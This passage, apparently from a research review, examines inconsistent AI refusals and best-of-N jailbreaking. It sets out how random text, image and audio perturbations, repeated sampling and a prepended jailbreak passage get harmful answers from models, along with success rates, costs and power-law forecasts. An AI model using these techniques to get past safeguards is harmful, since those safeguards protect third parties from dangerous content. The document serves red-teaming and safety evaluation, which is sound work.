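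The evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models of 2026, is an account from a user. Cloudflare, an internet security and infrastructure company, tested the model on Cloudflare's own code. The version it used lacked the additional safeguards of publicly available models. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project but agreed after an unrelated change to the project's setup, although the code was identical. In another case, the model found and confirmed several serious bugs but refused to write a program demonstrating them, then gave a different answer when the request was framed differently.

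Those cases resemble prompt variation, but Cloudflare adds that even an identical request could produce different outcomes across runs. It concludes that the model's refusals were real but too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary. Cloudflare's account shows that a very capable model can rule both ways, but it gives no counts, so we can't tell how often this happens.

Larsen's percentages cannot fill that gap. Jordan's are mostly lower, but Jordan used milder prompts, four repeats instead of twenty, and stricter grading. A model's settings may also matter more than its size. GPT-5.6 sol, the steadiest model in Jordan's repeats, often returned exactly the same text in the main experiment, which suggests that its default settings allow little randomness. Jordan sent the plainly harmful prompts only once, so the study does not show how often a leading model would reverse its refusal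 of one. The best-of-N experiments included thousands of attempts at such requests, but on models from 2024.

### Different readings of the same rule

A user can often gain more by switching models than by asking the same model again. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design, from benign to potentially dangerous, to 19 models, five times each. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent, a gap too wide for noise to plausibly explain. A model's tendency to refuse may come partly from outside its weights. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign that the refusals came from the service around the model.

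Companies write different specifications, so differences between their products could come from different rules or from different readings of similar rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) kept the rules the same, giving five open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. The models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. This is a different task from refusing a request, but it tests how a model reads its policy.

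For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85 percent for two rules, one about recognizing a right to equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit. A single dissenter among the five models counts as disagreement, so these figures do not mean that the panel was usually closely divided.

He and colleagues also tested whether the models tended to read rules narrowly or broadly. They asked for each judgment three times, once without guidance, once with an instruction to read the rule narrowly and once with an instruction to read it broadly. Where the two instructions led to opposite results, they checked which one matched the unguided judgment. All five models favored broad readings overall, some more than others, but the preference depended on the rule. Most models read a rule against toxicity and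 racism narrowly, while broad readings dominated for a rule about minimizing existential risks.

If two models interpret an identical rule differently, switching between them changes the judge but not the law. That is closer to judge shopping than to choosing another court.

Courts limit such differences with conventions about how to read a statute. He and colleagues turned some of these conventions into twelve reading strategies and tested each by telling all five models to use it on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they were given no strategy, but the benefit of a strategy varied by rule. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

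The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no judgment is

entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

where p is the share of readers who say yes and q the share who say no. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. A language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected versions that lowered the entropy without, in the view of most of their seven human reviewers, substantially changing the meaning. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 conversations.

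| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and association | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reductions are large, but some may come from making the rule easier to satisfy. The first rule originally required every answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the revision only forbids promoting or condoning it. An answer about gardening does nothing to oppose torture, so a literal reader would fail it under the old wording and pass it under the new one. He et al. acknowledge that readers can agree on an interpretation the rule's author did not intend.

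The rewriting test also used only one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, which applied each of the twelve strategies in turn. The new wordings made its judgments agree across those strategies. Nobody has tested whether they would also make five separately trained models agree with each other, which is what would reduce the gain from switching between models.

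## The 2024 best-of-N jailbreaking experiments

Larsen tried each request twenty times, and Jordan tried each at most five times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each request up to 10,000 times, with a small random change to the prompt each time. They got a harmful answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o on 89 percent of their test requests, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78 percent and from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 percent.

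Those were leading models in December 2024, when the paper appeared. By June 2026, Anthropic had retired even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, which came after the version in the experiments, according to its *Model deprecations*. The percentages therefore describe a past generation of models. The paper's tests of why repetition worked are more likely to apply to current models, because these still draw their words at random and process each new wording as a different input.

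### How the experiments worked

The method came out of work on models that accept speech. While looking for weaknesses in these models, Hughes and colleagues found that changing a single feature of a recording, such as its pitch, raised the success rate of harmful requests by at most about five percentage points. Combining several random changes and trying again after each failure worked far better. They used the same approach for text and images.

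All the main experiments used 159 requests from HarmBench, one of the two collections that Larsen later drew on. Hughes and colleagues left out its copyright requests, which were the least stable kind in Larsen's tests, so most of the remaining requests were ones a model should plainly refuse. They made random changes that still let a person tell what the request was. In text, they scrambled letters, added stray capitals and altered characters. In images, they varied the lettering and layout, and in recordings, they varied the speed, pitch and background sound.

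For each attempt, software altered the request, sent it to the model at a temperature of 1, and used GPT-4o to grade the answer. If GPT-4o classified the answer as harmful, the software recorded a success and stopped. Otherwise it altered the original request in a new way and tried again, up to a limit of 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The attack success rate at N is the share of test requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

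Small grading errors matter more with this many attempts. A grader that mistakes one refusal in a thousand for a harmful answer would do so about ten times in 10,000 attempts, so nearly every request would eventually seem to succeed. Hughes and colleagues therefore had the software ignore answers that were very short or just restated the request, and they read every answer that still counted as a success. When they overruled the grader, they scored the request as a failure and did not resume the attempts. Some of those requests would probably have succeeded later, so the published rates are too low in this respect.

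The success rates may, however, overstate how useful the answers were to an attacker. An answer counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. Hughes and colleagues report that most of the successful answers were comprehensive, but the definition did not require the instructions to work.

### Results for text, images and audio

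The table gives attack success rates for text, in percent.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 85 | 95 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66 | 85 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 74 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 63 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | 42 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 30 | 50 |

The success rates for smaller numbers of attempts are averages over simulated runs. Hughes and colleagues ran the attack once on each request, then repeatedly shuffled the order of its attempts. A request that first succeeded on the thousandth attempt therefore counts as having a 10 percent chance of succeeding within the first hundred.

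When the researchers sent each of 159 requests once, unmodified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one (0.6 percent) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. An attacker willing to try each request a hundred times could expect to succeed with Sonnet on about two fifths of them. A developer who tested Sonnet only with single, unmodified attempts would have concluded that it almost never breaks its policy on such requests.

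The attack was also cheap. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 attempts on GPT-4o at about $9, and of 10,000 attempts at $866. For the cheapest models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, grading made up about 95 percent of the cost. These figures support the premise that further rulings cost little, but also show that grading the answers can cost much more than getting them. An attacker with a single request could grade 100 answers by hand, but would struggle to grade 10,000.

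Images worked less well than text on every model that Hughes and colleagues tested with both. After 7,200 attempts, the success rate for images ranged from 25 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88 percent on Claude 3 Opus. For audio, it ranged from 59 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 87 percent on DiVA, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more vulnerable to speech than to text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less vulnerable to images, at 33 percent, than to text. An attacker who failed with one kind of input could sometimes do better with another on the same model and under the same policy.

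The researchers also attacked a version of Llama 3 trained with circuit breakers, which are meant to interrupt a model internally when it begins to produce harmful material. The attack succeeded on 52 percent of the requests, compared with 94 percent for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan, combines circuit breakers with other, undisclosed defenses. The standard attack succeeded on only 5 percent of requests to Cygnet, but the rate rose to 67 percent when Hughes and colleagues also gave the model their own instructions. Most of the answers that the grader marked as harmful broke off partway when the defense took effect, after the model had already given some harmful information.

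The attack also worked on reasoning models. In reply to a question about newer models on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the online post that announced the research, Hughes said the attack had a 69.2 percent success rate against OpenAI's o1-mini after 3,000 attempts. The rate was near 90 percent at the same point for GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model. The version published at the NeurIPS conference (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) adds o1 to the systems the attack defeats. The group had told other AI developers about the weakness before publishing.

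In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, another group (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the text attack on Llama 3 8B. They produced 5,000 variations of each of the 159 requests, and 26,946 of the 795,000 prompts succeeded (about 3.4 percent). This number is rough because they used the Llama model itself as the grader, but it shows that the attack can succeed on most requests even when few individual attempts work.

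### Resending a prompt and changing it

Each attempt in these attacks uses a new wording and gets a new random answer. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times unchanged, which is pure resampling, and compared the results with those from 500 random variations of the request.

At a temperature of 1, varying the prompt succeeded on about 24 percent of the requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66 percent for GPT-4o. The paper's discussion of this test roughly swaps the figures for Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the order here follows its table of costs and success rates, which fits the rest of the results better. The discussion also gives the improvement over resampling as 3.5-fold, 22-fold and 3.5-fold. If each of these belongs with the percentage beside it, resampling alone succeeded on roughly 7 percent of the requests for Gemini,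 2.5 percent for Sonnet and 19 percent for GPT-4o.

Someone who pressed "regenerate" 500 times on each of the 159 requests would thus have gotten a harmful answer from Sonnet on about four of them, compared with one on the first try. This is a small gain for so many attempts. For plainly harmful requests, then, most of the attack's gain came from rewording the request rather than from resampling, the equivalent of drawing another judge.

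The gap was similar for images and audio. Sonnet never gave a harmful answer when the researchers sent the same plain image of each request 500 times. For audio, varying the request worked 3 times as well as resampling on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as well on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

At a temperature of zero, resending an unaltered text prompt gained almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, but varying the prompt still worked. Hughes and colleagues report that in the full text attack of 10,000 attempts, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced success by 0.7 percent on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. The reduction was greater for audio. A company therefore could not have stopped the attack by removing randomness from the model's choice of words, because the attacker also introduced randomness by altering the prompt.

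Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar result one month earlier in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They tested 17 models, most of them small and open, on 450 harmful requests, and had each model always choose its highest-scoring next word. Trying 25 randomly altered versions of each request raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, three model families with safety training. Their standard for success was stricter than that of Hughes and colleagues. To guard against grader errors, they required a minimum share of the 25 answers to comply, and they used human ratings to set that share. Changing scattered characters worked better than inserting a string of random ones, and larger models tended to be safer.

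Earlier work had used the other source of chance, the sampling of the model's words. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues elicited jailbreaks by varying the sampling settings. An attacker can combine both sources by sending each variation of a request more than once. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that this can make an attack more efficient, whereas Hughes and colleagues had seen no benefit.

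### Lucky wordings and lucky answers

Hughes and colleagues tested whether the attack had found wordings that the model reliably accepts and an attacker could reuse. They sent each prompt that had produced a harmful answer 100 more times, unchanged. The table gives the average percentage of these repeats that produced harmful answers.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0 | 51.7 |
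| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9 | 15.0 |

The averages over the six models are 29 and 33 percent. The paper's summary gives 32 and 47 percent, which does not match its figures for the individual models. On every model, a prompt that had worked once failed more than half the time when the researchers sent it again at temperature 1.

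At a temperature of zero, most prompts either succeeded almost every time or failed almost every time. The right-hand column is therefore roughly the share of winning prompts that the model would normally accept. This was about half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about one in seven for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so most of Gemini's harmful answers came from prompts that it would normally have refused. This may also explain why lowering the temperature weakened the attack most on Gemini.

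Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds by exploiting randomness rather than by discovering prompts that reliably work. That seems right, but the wording also matters. About half of the requests still failed after 250 attempts on Sonnet, so a random variation of one of these usually had well under a 1 percent chance of working. If all variations of a request were equally effective, one that had worked once would be no more likely than the others to work on its next try. Sonnet's successful prompts worked 46 percent of the time on average when tried again, which is hard to explain unless some wordings were far better than others.

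The audio experiments give more direct evidence for this. When the researchers replayed recordings that had already succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Flash, about 15 percent of the answers were harmful. When they recreated the recordings with the same alterations, the rate fell to about 10 percent. The new files sounded identical to the old ones, but more than half of the numbers that make up the sound had changed slightly. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" reduced the rate to about 2.5 percent. If the model had ignored the details of a recording, the rate would have been the same in all three cases.

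So each attempt randomly samples both a wording, which makes the model more or less likely to comply, and an answer, which varies randomly even for the same wording. Unless the attacker sends the same prompt again, they usually can't tell whether a success came from a good wording or a lucky answer.

### The search for a pattern

Hughes and colleagues looked for a pattern in the variations that worked. They gave models lists of successful and failed text prompts and asked for a description of each list, but the models' descriptions did not reveal any difference between them. The researchers also found no significant relationship between the kind of change that worked and the subject of the request. A pattern would have let attackers skip most of the failures and given developers something specific to train against.

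The audio results were a little less clear. Alterations that worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to cluster together, and the model more often described the successful recordings as robotic or monotone. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell 1,804 successful and failed recordings apart, using the settings of the alterations and a numerical description of the original speech. Given a random pair of one successful and one failed recording, the best classifier would rank the successful one higher 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This pattern was too weak to save an attacker much work.

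Successes also did not transfer well from one request to another, so an attacker who succeeded with one had to start over with the next. Hughes and colleagues applied 480 random combinations of audio changes to all their spoken requests, and no combination worked on more than 4 percent of them. Searches for a combination that would work on many requests did little better, reaching 5 percent on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

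Attackers can succeed in fewer attempts by combining repetition with an ordinary jailbreak. The researchers placed a fixed passage before each request, designed to make the model more willing to comply in general, and applied random changes to the whole prompt. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the passage alone succeeded on only 6.3 percent of the requests. The standard attack needed 6,000 attempts to reach 74 percent without the passage, but only a few hundred with it. The passage seems to have raised the chance of success on each attempt, and that increase added up over repeated attempts. Testing a jailbreak once per request can thus make it seem nearly harmless when it would be very useful to someone who keeps trying.

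### What is hard for one model is hard for another

An attacker who fails on one model can try another, much as a litigant might choose a different court. Whether this helps depends partly on whether the same requests succeed easily on both models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each model by the number of attempts before the first success. Requests that never succeeded tied for last. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

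Most pairs of models had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8. These values are high given that the number of attempts before a success depends on luck, so even the same model does not produce the same ranking twice. When the researchers repeated the attack on GPT-4o mini with different random draws, the correlations between its runs were 0.78 and 0.86, so two different models could agree almost as well as two runs of one model.

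Some of this agreement may come from the grading. The same grader judged all the models by the same definition of success, and a request that a few relevant sentences can satisfy is easier than one that calls for a long technical procedure, whichever model answers it. Similar training could also produce this agreement, since companies probably agree more about which requests are most dangerous than about which of the others to refuse.

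Switching models could still help a great deal, because some were much easier to jailbreak than others. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 11 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 66 percent on Claude 3 Opus. Switching from Gemini to Opus for another 100 attempts would have gained more than making another 9,900 attempts on Gemini, which raised its rate only to 50 percent. The number of attempts needed for a single request also varied between runs, often by a factor of 100 or more. A request that had failed a thousand times on one model might therefore succeed quickly on another, partly through luck.

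The gain would have been smallest for the requests that had gone longest without a successful jailbreak, because these were usually among the hardest for the other models too. Shopping between these models was like choosing among courts that differ in generosity but mostly agree about which cases are weak. Moving to a more generous court helps a plaintiff with a middling case more than one with a very weak case, who may lose everywhere.

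The exception was the model with circuit breakers, whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with those of the other models. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that it offers a different kind of protection. This is mostly good for a company, since a different defense may stop requests that get through elsewhere. But if every company used a different defense, each would probably leave different requests exposed, and an attacker who could move freely between their models would need to find only one that allowed the request.

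## How success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker who stays with one model can still try again. How much that helps depends on p, the probability that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. Three of Larsen's twenty answers about the copyrighted passage complied in full, which suggests a p of about 15 percent. At that rate, five attempts have a 56 percent chance of producing at least one success. If p is one in ten thousand, five attempts will almost certainly all fail, but seven thousand give slightly better than even odds of at least one success.

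### One request

The calculation starts from failure. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, two in a row both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. A best-of-N attack needs only one success, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 1 percent, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63 percent of the time. The figure is below 100 percent because some runs of 100 contain two or three successes and others contain none. Reaching 95 percent takes about 300 attempts. If the two-dismissal rule limited a plaintiff to two filings, each with the same 1 percent chance, the plaintiff would succeed about 2 percent of the time.

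By the same arithmetic, a run of refusals proves little. A request that has been refused n times in a row could still have a p of about 3/n, because at that value a run of n refusals happens about one time in twenty. Twenty refusals are compatible with a p of 14 percent, and 10,000 refusals with a p of 0.03 percent.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) warns that it may not fit attacks that adapt as they go, or sets of requests that differ in difficulty. The independence assumption holds fairly well when each attempt goes to a fresh instance, but not when the attacker asks again in the same conversation or when the service starts blocking the user after the fiftieth try.

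Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker reuses a wording. Suppose one in ten random wordings makes a model comply half the time and the other nine never work. An attacker who uses a new wording each time has a p of 5 percent and a 40 percent chance of success in ten attempts. Sending one randomly chosen wording ten times gives only a 10 percent chance, because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked a wording that never works.

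In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli treats the number of wordings and the number of answers to each wording as two separate budgets. With N wordings and M answers to each,

chance of at least one success = 1 − [average over wordings of (1 − p for that wording)^M]^N

When M is 1, this reduces to the single-request formula, with p averaged over all the wordings. Biroli proves that for any request, sampling M answers to one random wording succeeds no more often than sampling one answer to each of M random wordings. Repeating a wording is more efficient only if a repeat takes less compute than a new wording, which can happen because the server has already processed the prompt. This accounts for the efficiency gain Biroli found but Hughes and colleagues did not.

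Resampling an unchanged request can still matter a great deal on a weak model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and used a grader that scored answers for being specific and convincing. With one answer per request, there were no successes. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests had at least one success, though some of the 100 answers were incoherent or off topic. A request with a 0.7 percent chance of success per attempt would fit this pattern, because a single attempt would fail more than 99 times in 100, but 100 attempts would produce at least one success about half the time.

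### An average over many requests

Researchers rarely report p for single requests. They report the attack success rate at N, averaged over a whole set of requests, and this average grows differently with N than a single request's chance of success. The table applies the formula to three invented requests and gives the percent chance of at least one success.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
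|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 65 | 10 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 100 | over 99.9 | 63 | 1 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 100 | over 99.9 | 10 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 88 |

For each request, the chance of still having failed falls exponentially, because every further attempt multiplies it by the same number, 1 − p. The average success rate across the requests rises much more slowly. The easy request is almost certain to have succeeded after 100 attempts and the middle one after 1,000, so nearly all the gain after that comes from the hard request.

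A tester who put the average success rate for one attempt, 3.7 percent, into the single-request formula would predict 98 percent success after 100 attempts. The true figure is 55 percent. Using the average treats three different requests as copies of an average one, which always makes the attack look stronger than it is.

### The power-law fit

The results of the 2024 experiments have the same slow climb. Hughes and colleagues found that a simple curve describes most of them:

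−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, as a fraction, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers fitted to each model. The left side is 0 when every request has succeeded and grows as the success rate falls. When the success rate is high, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. At 90 percent success, for example, it is 0.105 and that share is 0.10.

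This curve is a power law, so multiplying the attempts by ten always multiplies the left side by the same factor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates of 41, 63 and 78 percent after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts give left-side values of 0.89, 0.46 and 0.25, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the value. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line with slope −b.

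Hughes and colleagues describe the slope, b, as similar for many models, while a varies a lot. But a later fit to their data gives b as 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. At these values, ten times as many attempts divide −log(ASR) by 1.8 on Gemini and by 3.1 on GPT-4o mini.

The fit is mainly useful for forecasting. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at the end of each experiment. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). They were good for models that resisted the attack relatively well, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often. On GPT-4o, the observed points also curved slightly away from the fitted line, toward higher success rates.

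### Where the power law comes from

The fit is puzzling because the single-request formula contains no power law. After many attempts, −log of the chance of success on one request is close to (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes several of the same researchers, plots the 2024 data separately for each request. The decline is exponential for each request, as the formula predicts, but the average over the same requests follows a power law. The same pattern appears in small models that made repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

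They attribute the power law to the spread of p across the requests. After N attempts, requests with p well above 1/N have almost certainly succeeded and those with p well below 1/N almost certainly have not, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. Suppose half of the requests with p below one in a hundred are also below one in a thousand, half of those are below one in ten thousand, and so on. Then every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share, which is about what happened with Sonnet.

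Schaeffer and colleagues prove a precise version. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), then for large N the average obeys

−log(ASR) ≈ constant × N^(−b)

They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b can appear only if the density has that shape near zero. When b is below 1, as it is for all the models in the fit, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so there are many very hard requests. A smaller b means more of these requests, and success rises more slowly with additional attempts.

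Llama 3 8B was the exception in the 2024 data. Its success rate rose faster than any power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to a lack of hard requests. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so none had a per-attempt success probability p small enough to slow the average. Without such requests, the average success rate approaches 1 exponentially fast, much as it does for a single request.

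That explanation depends on the grader being accurate. Hughes and colleagues published a success rate of 94 percent, not 100, for a Llama model of this size. The gap is probably due to apparent successes that they rejected after reading the responses. If a few of those requests were very hard, Llama may have had a small tail after all.

The theorem attributes the curve's shape to the difficulty of the requests, but it doesn't explain why so many of them are so hard. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures: people who build test sets aim for a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to pursue data that form a neat pattern. On either account, b depends on the model, the attack and the set of requests together. Adding fifty easy requests to the set would change the curve even if the model stayed the same.

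The data also depart slightly from the assumption of independence. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 attacks ran in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, whereas their method assumes a fixed number of independent trials. They expect the effect to be minor but suspect it explains why two ways of estimating b agreed less closely for jailbreaks than for mathematics.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

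If the spread of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a small number of attempts and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers fix its shape. Roughly speaking, α controls how many requests have a p near 0, with a small α meaning many, and β controls how quickly the curve thins out toward 1. For large N, the model gives

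ASR at N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The bracket is a constant, so the unbroken share shrinks as N^(−α). When success is high, this is the curve of Hughes and colleagues with α in place of b.

Feng and colleagues use an α of 0.4 and a β of 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average success rate is 9 percent at one attempt, 73 percent at 100, 89 percent at 1,000 and 96 percent at 10,000. Halving α to 0.2 lowers these figures to 5, 49, 68 and 80 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 6,600 attempts when α is 0.4 and more than 11 million when it is 0.2. Their theorem also implies that success grows more slowly when α is smaller, although they remark at one point that a small α makes the risk grow rapidly.

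Their forecasting method has three steps. The tester makes n attempts at every request and counts the successes, finds the α and β that make those counts most probable, and then extends the observed success rate:

forecast at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 70 percent of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the remaining 30 percent is forecast to shrink by a factor of 2.5, to 12 percent, at 1,000 attempts.

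Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 requests as the 2024 study, with three attacks, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline, which put each request's observed success rate into the single-request formula, was off by 12.04 points. It fails because it assigns a p of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts and so predicts that the request will never succeed, although these requests account for most of the later growth.

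Some forecasts missed by more than the average, and the largest misses involved random changes to the text, the attack that Hughes and colleagues used. On GPT-4.1 mini, the forecast success rates at 1,000 attempts were 89.4 percent by one grader and 82.5 percent by the other, while the true rates were 92.6 and 88.6 percent. The power-law forecasts had also been too low for the models that were easiest to break.

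The method can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate how many would bring the success rate to 95 percent. In three cases their estimates were 466, 382 and 197, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A developer could therefore estimate, without running the full attack, roughly how many attempts it takes before a model's protection mostly fails.

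### Attacks that change places

An attack that does better than another with one attempt may do worse with a hundred, because attacks differ in how their success is spread over requests. For example, one attack might work 40 percent of the time on half of the requests and never on the others, while a second works 5 percent of the time on every request. With one attempt, the first succeeds on 20 percent of requests and the second on 5 percent. With 15 attempts, the second succeeds on 54 percent, while the first is at about 50 percent, its maximum.

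Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal on GPT-4.1 mini. At one attempt, random text changes succeeded less often than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that weakens refusals. By 15 attempts the random changes succeeded more often, and at 1,000 their success rate was 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for ADV-LLM, according to one of the graders. A company that ranked threats by their success at one attempt would have ranked random changes below ADV-LLM.

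Nguyen and colleagues report a second case, on the small model Vicuna 7B, but its cause is less clear. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64 percent success rate when it could collect up to 25 answers, while one that wraps the request in a fictional story had a 32 percent success rate with only one answer. When both could collect at most five, the story attack led by 50 percentage points. The number of answers may account for only part of the change, because the researchers had also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one.

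### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Two later studies question whether the power law continues. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that it can give way to something faster. They drew repeated answers from small Llama and OLMo models, with and without a string of machine-optimized text added to each request. Without the added text, the curve was close to a power law. With a strong enough string, the unbroken share fell as

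constant × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The last factor is exponential and eventually outweighs the rest. In their model, μ is zero if some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, and positive if every request has some minimum chance of an unsafe answer. If that minimum were 1 percent, fewer than one request in 20,000 would still have produced no unsafe answer after 1,000 attempts. The shift away from a power law depended on the strength of the attack relative to the model. Llama 3.2 3B departed clearly from a power law under the added text, while a stronger OpenAI model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still roughly followed a power law.

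Biroli disagrees with both the original power law and the exponential ending. In this account, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. Extremely small values of p are then rarer than a Beta distribution implies, so the average speeds up as the attack goes on. The exponent drifts upward with N instead of staying constant.

Biroli tested this on open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, which an outside user could not do, but the mathematical model also fitted a smaller test with altered characters. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. Ten times as many attempts would roughly halve the unbroken share at the start of that range and divide it by almost eight at the end. A second, stricter grader gave lower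 exponents but the same steady rise.

The drift also affects forecasts. Biroli fitted three curves to the first 100 variations of each request and extended them to 10,000. With the main grader, the bell-curve model's forecasts of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both Qwen models tested. The Beta model of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. The bell-curve model also did better when the stricter grader supplied the labels.

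Biroli attributes the exponential ending to the size of the test set. In the table of three invented requests, the first two contribute almost nothing to the average after 1,000 attempts, so the rest of the curve is the hard request's exponential. The same thing must eventually happen with 159 requests or 400. Once a single request accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, the average follows that request's curve, regardless of how the average over the broader population of requests would behave. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests. Each subset followed the common curve at first and then diverged from it, and larger subsets diverged later.

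This is good evidence that a small test set can produce an exponential ending by itself, but it does not establish that Halder and colleagues saw only that effect. Their crossover appeared when they added optimized text, and Biroli excludes such attacks from the bell-curve model because the attempts build on one another instead of being independent draws. The two explanations, a true minimum p for all requests and the last request in a finite list, also predict similar results. Under either one, a strong optimized string raises the p of the hardest request, which would bring on the exponential ending sooner.

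Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with several times as many requests could help separate the explanations. If the break moved to a larger number of attempts as the set of requests grew, as it did in Biroli's subsets, the size of the set would be the cause. If the break did not move, a real minimum would be more plausible.

The evidence for the upward drift is stronger, at least for small models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, no single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures until after 5,000 attempts, so one hard request cannot explain the rise up to 3,000. The drift also fits the errors of Hughes and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, who both underestimated success where the attack worked best, because a fixed exponent estimated early in an attack will be too small later. But nobody has measured the drift on a leading commercial model, and over a single tenfold increase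 in attempts the rival curves usually differ by only a few percentage points.

### Whether enough attempts would break any request

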